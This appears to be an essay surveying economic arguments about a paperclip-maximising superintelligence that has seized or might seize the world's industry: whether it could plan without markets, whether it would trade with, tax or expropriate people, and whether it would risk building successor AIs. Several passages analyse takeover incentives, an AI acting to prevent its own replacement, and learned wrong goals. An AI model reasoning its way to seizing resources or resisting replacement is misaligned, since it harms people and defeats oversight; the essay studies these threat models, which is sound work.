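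These facts also go out of date. Hayek held that economic problems arise only because things change, and that even a highly mechanised plant needs constant small adjustments to keep running, such as turning to another supplier when one fails to deliver. Prices let people adjust without knowing the cause of a change. If a source of tin fails, tin becomes more expensive, and its users use less or switch to something else, though hardly any of them know why the price rose.

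Hayek described the knowledge problem as one of using resources that only particular people know about, for ends whose importance only those people know. An AI with a narrow target can ignore those people's ends, but it still has to know about their resources. Worn rollers in a steel mill, for example, waste steel whatever the steel is for. A single goal therefore weakens Hayek's argument about time and place less than it weakens the other two.

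The example also suggests a limit to the damage. The steel runs out early, so the optimiser finds out that something is wrong, and with only two processes it can soon work out which recipe was wrong. If ten thousand processes drew on the same warehouse, it could infer much less from an empty shelf and would need a meter or an observer at each machine.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Meters cannot record facts that do not exist yet, and Hayek argued in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), that competition brings out facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. He compared it to a race, which nobody would hold if they knew in advance who would win. He also thought that much of what people know is an ability to notice certain things, which they can use only when they can see from prices what is worth looking for. They could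 not write this knowledge down for a government agency beforehand.

Kirzner (1984), in *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem*, added that a planner can search for a fact only if it knows that it lacks it. Suppose someone needs to speak to a colleague and looks for the telephone number. The number may already be on a list beside the phone, or the colleague may be in the room, or may be the wrong person to ask. A perfectly efficient search for the number reveals none of this, because the searcher doesn't know there is anything else to find out. Kirzner argued that this problem affects every plan, including one person's plan for a single purpose. A market eases it because one person's mistake creates a chance for another to profit, which attracts the attention of people who were not searching for anything.

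Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* applies these ideas to AI. It describes a bank manager who senses in a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower but could not list the cues. A model might learn from recordings of such meetings, but someone has to decide what to record, and the model will reflect that person's view of what matters. The essay's main example of knowledge that competition creates is the Walkman, which Akio Morita of Sony launched in 1979 even though the company's surveys consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record. People came to want one partly because it existed, so no amount of earlier data would have revealed the demand.

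The Walkman, like many examples in this literature, matters a great deal to a planner trying to please people but not at all to one making paperclips. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, borrows another example from the economist Lynne Kiesling, who points out that people do not know what they would pay for a can of sparkling water until they have walked five miles in the heat and reached a café. Cosmos Institute concludes that central planning would destroy the system the planner needs to model. Much of what would be lost, though, is information about human wants, which a paperclip maximiser has no use for.

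The AI would still have to discover better ways of making things, but a laboratory can test whether a new alloy can be drawn into thin wire without snapping, and it doesn't need a market to do so. Hayek said that science looks for general facts, while competition finds particular and temporary ones. An AI that is very good at research could find the general facts for itself. The temporary ones are part of what Hayek called knowledge of time and place.

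Kirzner's point applies in full whatever the optimiser's goal is. An optimiser that doesn't know what it is missing will not look for it, however intelligent it is. It could set a million copies of itself to look for neglected opportunities, but copies with the same training may well overlook the same things. A market has an advantage here because the people in it have led different lives, so they are less likely to all overlook the same opportunities.

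How much this matters is hard to test. Hayek admitted that nobody can measure how well competition uncovers unknown facts, because the experimenter would have to know those facts already. He relied instead on history, where he thought competitive societies had plainly done better. Cosmos Institute allows that future systems might overcome all its objections, but notes that nobody has built such systems and puts the burden of proof on those who expect them. That is a fair demand of someone who wants to abolish markets today, but a weaker objection to a thought experiment that assumes a superintelligence.

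### Moving the knowledge to the centre

Machines may be able to collect much of the knowledge that Hayek thought no one could collect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens his case by turning know-how that used to stay in people's heads into data that a head office can copy, and by letting one decision-maker process far more data than a person could.

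They make the argument with a model of a business such as a café chain. Each local manager can put effort into learning the tastes of her neighbourhood, and she has more reason to do so if she owns her café. If the knowledge she gains cannot leave her head, the chain does best when she owns it. This is Hayek's conclusion in the language of property rights. But if AI can copy her knowledge to headquarters, coordination starts to count for more. In a chain with two managers, central ownership is certain to be better if

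λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which coordination from headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the fraction of that value, before coordination, that she could achieve alone.

Headquarters may also be unable to keep track of every café. If there are *N* of them and it can handle only *K*, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, central control requires coordination to multiply the value of effort by about 12 if headquarters can handle ten cafés, but by only about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. On this model, a large increase in processing power could shift control to the centre even if coordination became no more valuable.

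Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to businesses that began centralising well before modern AI. In the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its software was writing restocking orders for individual stores. These cases are evidence that a head office can absorb a lot of local knowledge, but not that it could replace the economy around it, because both companies bought their supplies at market prices.

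The model is also about people who need a reason to make an effort. An optimiser that ran its factories with machines would not have to motivate them with a share of the business. This removes one of the main advantages of local ownership, but the practical reasons for local decisions remain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that AI systems do worse in rare situations, for which there is little data, and that signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to make some decisions itself. They also expect local decisions to keep an advantage in turbulent times, which would include the months after an AI seized the world's industry.

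People disagree about how much tacit skill AI can pick up from data. But it has learned to drive, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi gave as an example of a skill that theory alone could not teach.

### The size of the calculation

Even if the optimiser gathered all the recipes, it would still have to find a good plan. Mises thought that the number of equations someone would have to solve afresh every day was enough to make the idea absurd. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) examines socialist planning using computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size.

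For plans like the one with two processes, the computing needed grows as a power of the number of quantities to be decided. This is much slower than exponential growth, but it can still be steep. If the power is 3.5, a plan a thousand times as large takes about 30 billion times as much computing. Plans also get large quickly, because a detailed plan has to treat the same steel as a different good in each place and month. Steel in Ohio in March is no use to a factory in Osaka that needs it in January. The problem is harder still if the optimiser must build some factories whole or not at all.

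Some related calculations are quick. Fernández Salguero's program took less than a hundredth of a second to work out how much each of 2,600 linked industries would have to produce to meet given demands. But each industry had only one recipe, so the program did not have to choose between recipes.

The amount of computation required is a strong objection to finding the best possible plan for a whole economy in full detail. Markets don't find that plan either. An optimiser could group similar goods together, settle for a plan that was roughly right, and correct it as it went along. It would make fewer paperclips than a perfect planner, but it could continue making them.

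### Prices inside one organisation

An optimiser does not need to gather all its knowledge in one place. Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to the "man on the spot" and send him only the information he needs to fit in with everyone else, mostly as prices. This solution does not require the man on the spot to be human or to own the factory. An AI could put a copy of itself in every steelworks and let each copy act on what it saw there.

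The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed something similar for socialism in the 1930s. As summarised by the economist Robert Heilbroner, whom Boettke and colleagues quote, a planning board need not gather all the information that Mises said it could not collect, because it can watch its warehouses. The board lowers the price of a good when stocks rise and raises the price when they run down. Lange later described the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

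The worn rollers show how this would work. The copy of the AI that runs process 1 notices that each run now takes 2.5 units of steel. At the old internal prices of 4 for steel and 2 for machine-hours, a run costs the equivalent of 12 paperclips and makes only 10, so the copy cuts back. Steel piles up in the warehouse, and the centre lowers its price. Process 2 now looks profitable and expands, so machine-hours run short and the centre raises their price. At prices of 3 and 2.5, which are the shadow prices of the best plan, both processes break even. The centre reaches these prices without learning that the rollers are worn. In this example it must also set quantities, because a process that exactly breaks even does so at any scale, and prices alone therefore don't determine how much to run it.

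Mises's first objection to schemes like this was that trial and error works only if one can recognise success. Paul Ehrlich, who tested hundreds of drugs against syphilis, could see which one worked. A business can recognise success by its profit, but a socialist director has no prices from which to calculate profit. A paperclip maximiser is more like Ehrlich, since it can count paperclips. But the count measures only the result of the whole plan, so the optimiser cannot tell from it which of ten thousand decisions was bad. To find out, it needs good internal prices, which depend on accurate measurements by its copies in the factories.

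Mises also objected that socialist managers would only be playing at markets, because they would not be risking their own money. Cosmos Institute makes a similar point about its bank manager, whose judgement is sharper because a bad loan would damage her reputation. This is a good reason to doubt human managers with nothing at stake. Copies of the optimiser that cared about paperclips as much as it did would be careful without risking their own money, though the optimiser would have to be sure that they did care.

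Murray Rothbard, a student of Mises, made a more sweeping claim, which Davidson uses to argue that AI cannot make central planning work. Rothbard said that a company can value what one of its departments supplies to another only because outside markets set prices for similar things. If one firm owned everything, there would be no outside markets, and it could not calculate at all. Davidson cites General Motors, which found during a downturn in 1924 that it had no reliable figures for the sales of its own cars. Its president, Alfred Sloan, had to set up a system of dealer reports and buy data on new registrations.

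Rothbard was wrong, as a matter of logic, about a firm with one measurable goal, because the prices of 4 and 2 did not come from a market. The General Motors case doesn't support him much either. The company lacked information about its customers, and it got that information by counting cars. A paperclip maximiser would not need information about customers.

Davidson also argues that AI is backward-looking because it learns from past data, whereas an entrepreneur has to imagine something new. He was writing about the language models of 2023, and even if he was right about them, his description does not fit the AI in Bostrom's scenario, which is by definition better than people at research.

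### A simulated contest

Fernández Salguero's main experiment compared a planner with two markets in computer-generated economies. Each economy had 150 industries in ten regions, with 140 firms and a random input-output table. The planner saw consumers' demand with an average error of about 3 per cent, worked out from the table how much each industry should produce, and gave priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms responded to profit margins, and prices rose or fell with shortages over ten rounds. The other market, which Fernández Salguero calls a meta-market, had steadier prices and more protection against shortages. A scoring program combined 11 kinds of loss, including unmet need, inequality, pollution and corruption.

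| Average loss (lower is better) | Planner | Ordinary market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten training economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |

The planner also beat both markets in each of another 100 economies. An automated search found no disruptions that would make the planner lose to the meta-market, although the search ran for only 18 steps from one starting point in each of five kinds of economy.

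Fernández Salguero warns that none of this shows planning to be better in reality, and the study gives strong reasons to agree. The program assigned firms to industries at random, so in a typical economy 61 of the 150 industries had no firm, and no firm could enter them. But the planner set an output target for every industry. The program also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, whatever the planner did.

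The experiment is especially weak evidence against Hayek, because the program gave the planner the true input-output table, which shows what inputs each product requires. A paperclip maximiser would have to find this out. The planner did have to estimate what consumers wanted, but a paperclip maximiser would not need to know that.

An economy with only one good gives a rough idea of how much wrong recipes could matter. Suppose that making one unit of the good uses up 0.55 of a unit. To have one unit left over, the economy must make about 2.2. If the true figure is 10 per cent higher, at 0.605, it must make about 2.5, which is 14 per cent more than planned. If making a unit instead uses up 0.82 of a unit, the economy must make about 5.6 units to have one left over. If the true figure is again 10 per cent higher, it must make 10.2, nearly twice as much as planned. The corresponding measure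 was 0.55 in most of the simulated economies and 0.82 in the most interdependent ones. A fair test would have made the planner estimate the recipes in both kinds of economy, and the planner might have done much worse in the most interdependent ones.

### Waste or failure

Hayek argued against planning mostly by comparing it with the market. In the 1968 lecture, he said that it was unfair to judge the market against an ideal that nobody can reach, and that it should be compared with the other methods available. He conceded that an economy could produce more than the market does if someone could enter into a computer all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire. On this account, a planner without that knowledge is wasteful, to a degree that depends on how much it knows. Only Mises claimed that a planner could not plan at all, because it would lack a common unit, which paperclips would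 provide for an AI that maximises them.

Waste would matter most to an optimiser that still had rivals. If Hanson is right that a single project has trouble outgrowing the rest of the economy, one that also misjudged its recipes would fall further behind. An optimiser that already controlled everything would have no rivals, so waste would only reduce its output. The misinformed planner with the worn rollers, for example, still made between 400 and 480 of a possible 500 paperclips.

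Even a planner without rivals would fail if it wasted too much. The invented economy of steel, energy and machines could grow by a factor of about 2.16 each period. If bad planning wasted half its output, it would still grow by about 8 per cent a period. If more than about 54 per cent were wasted, the economy would not replace what it used up and would shrink until nothing was left. Nobody knows where this threshold lies for real industry, but ordinary waste would stop a planner only if it planned very badly or the margin were much thinner than in the example.

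A single unknown dependency could do more harm than a large amount of ordinary waste. When recipes are rigid, one missing input is enough to stop production, and if Kirzner is right, the optimiser might not know that the input mattered. Neyer feared this too. In today's economy, the people who depend on a missing input usually notice and look for another source, as the buyers of helium did. If the optimiser had already got rid of those people, its own copies would have to notice in time, and they would have only their stocks to run on while they worked out what was missing.

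## The view that a rational optimiser would trade or tax

Some economists think an optimiser that found people useful would buy what they produce, or at worst tax it, because taking everything at once would leave it with less in the long run. They assume that the AI would use fewer resources getting something it wants from people than getting it in other ways. Their argument does not depend on the AI caring about people or on people being able to defeat it.

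### Trading with a better producer

The case for trade rests on comparative advantage, which economists usually trace to David Ricardo's work of 1817. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make that good than anyone else would. It can have this advantage even if another producer is better at making everything.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser needs zinc to coat its paperclips and chips to run on. An hour's work can produce either of these amounts:

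| | Chips | Tons of zinc |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 12 | 6 |
| A person | 1 | 2 |

The AI is twelve times as good as a person at making chips and three times as good at producing zinc. But for each ton of zinc it produces, it gives up two chips, whereas a person gives up only half a chip. People therefore have a comparative advantage in zinc, and both sides gain from trading zinc at any price between half a chip and two chips a ton.

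Suppose a ton of zinc trades for one chip and the AI wants 60 tons. The AI would need ten hours to produce the zinc, but only five to make 60 chips and trade them for it. The people spend 30 hours producing the zinc and get chips that would have taken them 60 hours to make.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist and blogger Noah Smith answers the common objection that the AI could copy itself and do both jobs. Every copy uses computing power, and the supply is limited at any time. Suppose an AI using a certain amount of computing power creates $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, while a human doctor creates only $200. If the AI could use the same computing power to create $2,000 of value in electrical engineering, it makes sense to leave the patient to the human doctor.

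Smith's argument depends on what limits the supply of AI. If the number of chip factories is the limit, depriving people of energy would not produce more AI. If energy is the limit, it would, and Smith accepts that AI's owners might then bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. He expects governments to prevent this, but they could not do so after an AI had taken over.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that once computers could do every kind of work, a worker could earn at most the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. In the zinc example, a person produces two tons in an hour, which saves the AI 20 minutes. The AI can make four chips in that time, so it would pay the person at most four chips an hour.

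In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than before such AI existed, but their share of all income falls towards zero as computing power grows. He cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and up to 10⁵⁴ for all the computers that might eventually exist. On those figures, the brains of eight billion people would supply less than one part in 10²⁵ of all computing power. People could live well on a tiny share of an enormous economy. But an AI that controlled the economy would lose almost nothing by doing without their work, so even a slight advantage in getting rid of them could outweigh that loss.

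### Punishment and rivals

An AI that is stronger than its trading partners can take what they have instead of trading for it. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) models this choice for an AI that wants zinc for its paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. He assumes that it can control any other AIs it puts to work, unlike the AI in an earlier model by Gans. He considers four situations, each worse for people than the one before.

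At the start, a government can still punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI would rather steal zinc than buy it, but would rather buy it than steal it and be punished. It therefore trades if it expects people to punish theft. They will do so only if punishing the AI harms them less than putting up with the theft, so small thefts may go unpunished.

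This assumes that an AI can trade legally, which it cannot do today because it has no right to own property or enforce a contract. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that current law gives both sides a reason to strike first. A company whose AI shares only 40 per cent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, and the AI will want to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue. They argue that billions of small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer cure, would give both sides more to lose from a war. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. Their proposal concerns AIs of moderate power, and they acknowledge that it works only while people have something to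 sell.

Thompson next supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that equally strong AIs control neighbouring territories. If the local AI takes everything, people move to a rival's territory and take some of their productive capacity with them. An AI that cares enough about future income therefore takes less. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". This competition protects people only if they can leave and the rival would take less from them. The AIs might also agree not to compete, which would remove the protection.

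### When taxing beats seizing

For the case where a single AI dominates and people cannot escape, Thompson relies on an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. A ruler who expects to stay in power has a stake in his subjects' prosperity, because he can take a share of what they produce every year. Thompson's AI never buys zinc in this case, since it can get zinc without paying. It chooses between taxing people yearly, which leaves them a reason to keep producing, and seizing everything now, which reduces what it can collect later.

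Let *S* be the gain from taking everything now, *T* the yearly tax and *s* the yearly yield after a seizure. The AI's patience, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values getting something next year compared with getting it now. If δ is 0.9, it values 100 tons of zinc next year as much as 90 tons today.

Taxing for ever is worth *T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − δ). Seizing is worth *S* now and *s* in every later year, or *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ) in total. The AI prefers to tax if

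*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The left-hand side is what the AI would lose in future years by seizing, discounted for the delay. The right-hand side is what it gives up this year by taxing instead.

Suppose *S* is 100 and *T* is 30. The patience the AI needs then depends on *s*:

| Yearly yield after a seizure (*s*) | Lowest δ at which the AI taxes |
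|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 28 | 0.97 |
| 30 or more | No patience is enough |

An AI with a δ of 0.9 values the tax at 300. If *s* is 10, it values a seizure at 190, so it taxes. If *s* is 28, it values a seizure at 352, so it takes everything. The AI is equally patient in both cases, but in the second it loses little by ruining the people it could have taxed.

Thompson assumes that *s* is less than *T* because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more, and may have lost the means to do so. This is plausible as long as the zinc has to come from people. But if the AI could run the seized mines with its own robots, *s* would include whatever the robots produced. Thompson again appeals to comparative advantage, arguing that the AI's processing power might be better used to design nanomachines than to mine zinc. But human miners would be worth keeping only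 if they cost less than robots that could do the same work.

He also expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But it might still expect to lose power. If it expected a one-in-four chance each year that someone would shut it down, δ could be no higher than 0.75, and it would seize everything even with *s* at 10.

A patient optimiser might also want resources early to invest them. In the invented economy of steel, energy and machines, resources put back into production grew by a factor of 2.16 each period, so something received one period late was worth less than half as much as the same thing received now, even to a planner that did not mind waiting. With *S* at 100, *T* at 30 and *s* at 10, a perfectly patient AI would seize everything if it could grow its resources by more than about 29 per cent a year. Taxing could still be better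 if the human economy were also growing and the yearly tax grew with it.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot escape it, and it is impatient. But his inequality suggests that impatience is unnecessary, because once *s* reaches *T*, an AI that nobody can punish or escape will seize everything however patient it is.

### Refusing to produce

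In Thompson's bleakest situation, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so future taxes give it no reason to hold back. Thompson adapts economist Peter Leeson's model of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. In this model, people protect themselves by producing only what they need to live, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. To get more zinc, the AI has to pay in advance, because it cannot steal zinc that nobody has produced.

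The AI will pay for the zinc if it values it highly enough compared with what it could do by ignoring people. If immediate delivery is worth 50 to the AI and that alternative is worth 40, it will pay as long as it values later delivery at least 80 per cent as much as immediate delivery.

When people produce very little, the model's AI can steal from them, trade with them or ignore them, but the model leaves out the obvious alternative of forcing them to work. An AI strong enough to take all their zinc could presumably also threaten anyone who stopped mining. The strategy of producing little also requires people to act together, and each of them might be tempted to make a private bargain with the AI.

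### What Ricardo's theorem compares

Ricardo's two countries can each refuse to trade and live on what they make, so neither accepts a deal that would leave it worse off than not trading. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay on a discussion forum, points out that the theorem does not apply without the option to refuse. It imagines a dictator of England who conquers Portugal. He would still want each country to make what it was relatively good at, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on his preferences. A slaveholder could likewise use comparative advantage to decide which work to give to which slave.

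Ricardo's theorem shows that trading with people can be better for an AI than leaving them alone, but not that trading is better than taking their land. Yudkowsky stressed this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*. He wrote that Europeans did not always do best by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because the land could be worth more than the Native Americans' labour. A conqueror can also trade with people and take their land, as Europeans did for generations while trading with Native Americans for furs and deerskins.

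The land and energy that people use would become more valuable to the AI as it improved. In the zinc example, suppose the resources that support a person for an hour of work could instead run the AI for a quarter of an hour. The AI would produce one and a half tons of zinc in that time, but the person produces two, so the person is worth keeping. Now suppose the AI becomes ten times better at making both chips and zinc. To make a ton of zinc, the AI still gives up two chips and a person half a chip, so people have the same comparative advantage. But the AI could now use the resources that support a person for an hour to produce 15 tons of zinc, instead of the person's two.

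Yudkowsky illustrates this with sunlight. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, which he compares to $77 of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault would hardly miss $77, but that does not lead him to give it to strangers. People could keep their sunlight through trade only if they used it to produce something that a superintelligence valued more than what it could make itself with the same light.

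Some models do not lead to trade. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) finds that when some agents are much more powerful than others, the weaker agents do not adopt the stronger agents' products or services and so gain nothing from them. This shows that the gains from trade depend on how a model describes the partners and their choices, though it does not refute Ricardo.

### The fate of the horses

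The best-known historical analogy comes from Leontief, the economist who developed input-output tables. He warned that new technology might replace workers as engines had replaced horses.

Horses did well during most of the Industrial Revolution. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how the railway between Liverpool and Manchester reduced the number of daily coaches from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But the railways also brought more goods and passengers to stations, and horses carried them locally. The number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, the number of horses rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920 (Albrecht, 2026, *You are not a horse*). Cars and tractors then replaced horses in almost all their work. By 1960 the American horse population was 85 per cent below its peak.

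Horses kept their comparative advantage throughout. The essay on horse employment compares a horse that can plough one acre a day or move a ton of goods five miles with a tractor that can plough five acres or move a ton 50 miles. The horse gives up less transport for each acre it ploughs, so it should plough. Each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to move a ton another ten miles. If that extra transport earns less than it costs to keep the horse, the farmer does better without the horse.

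The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but this did not save the horses, because they also needed stables, land and people's time. Similarly, an AI economy could make many human necessities cheaper while making land or energy too expensive for people to use.

People could also keep their jobs and still earn too little to live on. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy of 14 people and adds AI that matches an average person. All 14 keep their jobs, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' wages from 2.41 to 1.30. If living cost two units, the specialists could still support themselves but the coordinators could not. In the model, people can also keep working alongside a superintelligence, but only if their pay is at least as good as their alternative.

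Farmers did not treat their horses as a pure optimiser would have. Many kept their old animals after buying a tractor, partly out of affection, and in 1940 federally inspected slaughterhouses took only about 6 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms. A paperclip maximiser would have no such affection for people.

### Why people might fare better

In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argues that general-purpose AI would still leave people with valuable work to do. He notes that workers have received 50 to 60 per cent of national income for at least 200 years, even though machines have taken over most of the work that people did in 1800. Leontief's warnings of mass unemployment have not come true so far. But demand for horses also held up until engines could do nearly all their work.

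In *What about the horses*, Tabarrok explains why he expects people to do better than horses did. Engines were better than horses at all their tasks by roughly the same factor, he says, whereas AI will be far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others. Unlike horses, which could not drive tractors, people can also use new tools. He adds that people own the AIs, so they will spend some of the proceeds on things that other people make.

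Commenters on his post disputed the comparison with engines. Horses could find their own food, heal from injuries and reproduce, but engines replaced them anyway. One commenter estimated that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. Another imagined AIs that did everything better than people and used 10 watts each, compared with about 100 for a person. An employer could then run ten AIs on one person's energy, so differences in skill from task to task would not help people much.

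Albrecht replies that human work would become worthless only if every dollar went on things that no person had helped to make or deliver. Suppose AI alone produces what people buy with 85 per cent of their spending, and the other 15 per cent goes on things like care for the elderly and live performance, where labour accounts for at least 30 per cent of the value. Workers would still receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 per cent, of all spending. He also notes that as people grow richer, they tend to spend more on services, which generally involve a lot of human work.

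These are reasonable arguments against mass unemployment in an economy whose customers are human. They are much weaker when applied to a paperclip maximiser that has taken over, because people would no longer own the AI or decide how to spend the money. The AI would not pay for a concert or a nurse unless this increased the supply of paperclips. Tabarrok's reason most relevant to a takeover is that people and machines are good at different things. Even that difference would protect people only while their work was worth more to the AI than the resources that kept them alive.

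### Life under the tax

Thompson's AI would rule like a self-interested autocrat and leave people only as much as kept its own future income high. He does not claim that they would live well. Suppose, for example, that people would produce 100 units a year untaxed, and that output falls by one unit for every percentage point of tax. At a tax rate of 40 per cent, they produce 60 units and the AI gets 24. At 50 per cent they produce 50 and it gets 25, but at 60 per cent they produce 40 and it gets 24. The AI therefore chooses 50 per cent, which leaves people 25 units instead of the 100 they would have without the tax.

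People might get more if the AI could convince them that it would not raise the tax later. Thompson suggests that the AI might set a fixed schedule or a maximum share, as some rulers have done to encourage their subjects to invest. But no court could hold an all-powerful AI to such a promise, so people would have to trust that the AI still benefited from keeping it.

If the AI could watch everyone closely and compel them to work, it would not need to leave them an incentive. Thompson also considers this possibility and describes the AI as a rational slave-owner. It would provide food, healthcare and education where these raised output by more than they cost, and it would avoid torture that made people less productive. He calls this a protection against pointless cruelty, but it would not protect people from cruelty that increased production.

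It also wouldn't protect everyone equally. Thompson treats humanity as a single player, but a real AI could decide which people to keep. It would have a reason to feed children if it expected to need workers in 20 years, but not to support people too old or ill to work, unless their relatives would work harder if they knew they were safe. If it needed only a million miners, the model would give it no reason to keep eight billion people alive.

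## The view that an optimiser could not safely delegate

Thompson assumes that his AI can control the other AIs it puts to work. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, assumes the opposite. In his model, a paperclip maximiser could take over only with the help of an AI that specialised in gaining power. The maximiser could no more control that AI than people could control a superintelligence, so it would never switch it on.

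Bostrom's control problem is how the makers of a superintelligence can ensure that it does not harm their interests. Economists study a milder version, in which an employer has to rely on a manager who wants something different. Gans thinks the usual remedies are too imperfect to trust when the manager is a superintelligence, and he argues that an AI would have the same trouble with the agents it delegated to.

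### An economy run on strength

Gans starts from the jungle, a model by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. In the jungle, anyone can take everything from anyone weaker, taking uses up no resources, and the weak cannot band together. People have strengths from 0 to 1, and those of strength *s* hold an amount *f*(*s*) of resources. If an AI is stronger than the strongest person and can always use more resources, it takes everything.

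That doesn't explain why a paperclip maker would try to acquire every resource. With today's technology it would have no use for farmland, but it could spend resources on research into making paperclips from other materials. Suppose that spending θ units on research makes *r*(θ) units usable, which leaves *r*(θ) − θ for paperclips. The AI should keep spending until one more unit spent on research makes only one more unit usable. If *r*(θ) is 20√θ, for example, it should spend 100 units, which makes 200 usable and leaves 100 for paperclips.

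The AI also has to become strong. When someone first switches it on, its strength is 0. Reaching strength *y* costs *c*(*y*) and lets it take everything from people weaker than *y*, so the amount left for paperclips is

∫₀^*y* *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*)

The AI will take everything if *f*(*s*) > *c*′(*s*) at every level of strength, meaning that overpowering the next person always gains more resources than it uses. The AI must also draw the resources for each step from what it has already taken, so the first step must require none.

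Suppose people hold 100 units in total, spread evenly, so that *f*(*s*) is always 100. If *c*(*y*) is 40*y*², the cost of the next step never rises above 80, so the AI takes all 100 units. It spends 40 of them on power and has 60 left for paperclips. If *c*(*y*) is 80*y*², the next step costs more than it brings in once *y* passes 0.625. The AI then takes 62.5 units, spends half of them on power and leaves the strongest three-eighths of people alone.

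### The offspring it would not switch on

So far, the AI buys power much as it would buy steel. Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with their own goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. He defends the first assumption by pointing to the benefits of specialisation, an idea Charles Babbage extended to mental work in 1832.

By his definition, the maker of a new AI has a control problem if the AI's goals differ from its maker's, it is stronger than its maker, and it wants more than it could get from people no stronger than its maker. If the last condition were not met, the AI could get all it wanted from others and would have no reason to rob its maker.

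The paperclip AI has a strength of 0, so a power-seeking offspring would be stronger than its parent as soon as it gained any power. The offspring would put everything it took into gaining more power. Even a rule that it must hand over whatever it did not need for this would give the parent nothing, because the offspring would need everything. The parent would then make no paperclips, but it could make some if it left the offspring switched off.

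The parent can safely employ research AIs, because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. A research AI would not create a power-seeking AI either, because it could lose its own resources. Gans's optimiser therefore keeps getting better at making paperclips, but it has to buy its materials. He concludes that its existence cannot make people worse off. This conclusion is too strong even if all trade is voluntary, since the AI could still bid up the price of energy, as Smith accepted.

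The argument has some force against anyone who is sure that the control problem is insoluble, because they would have to explain why a superintelligence could solve it. But the proof assumes that betrayal is certain. Suppose instead that the offspring has a probability *p* of being loyal, and that the parent could make *k* paperclips by trading or *K* by controlling the world. If those are its only options, an AI that maximises the expected number of paperclips should switch the offspring on whenever *pK* > *k*. If controlling the world would yield a million times as many paperclips as trading, any chance of loyalty above one in a million is enough.

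### An AI's reasons to fear a better one

The law professor Peter Salib, who co-wrote the proposal to give AIs legal rights, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that an AI must create specialists. He argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an improved AI threatens the original for the same reasons that a superintelligence threatens people. In his example, a paperclip AI builds a more capable AI to collect the world's steel, and the new AI soon starts taking apart the hardware its maker runs on.

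Salib thinks an AI would find it hard to give a successor its own goal, because the goal an AI learns may differ from the one its programmers reward. Suppose they reward an AI for making paperclips, and it makes them by bending metal. It may come to value bending metal for its own sake. Suppose it then trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. The programmers would be pleased with the extra paperclips, but the first AI would see the metal as wasted. It can copy the reward, which is readable code, but it may not know how to copy its own values, because they are spread across billions of numbers that it may not be able to interpret.

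Salib describes a simple experimental case of this. An AI was rewarded for opening chests in a virtual world, and each chest took one key. In training, there were always more chests than keys. When the experimenters provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI collected every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The experiment shows that an AI can learn the wrong goal, but not how often this would happen to an AI that understood its own training.

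According to Salib, whether an AI holds back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing that an improved AI might not share its goals, and aligning an improved AI (making sure it shares those goals).

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself for a while, then pauses | Moderate |
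| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself without pausing | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

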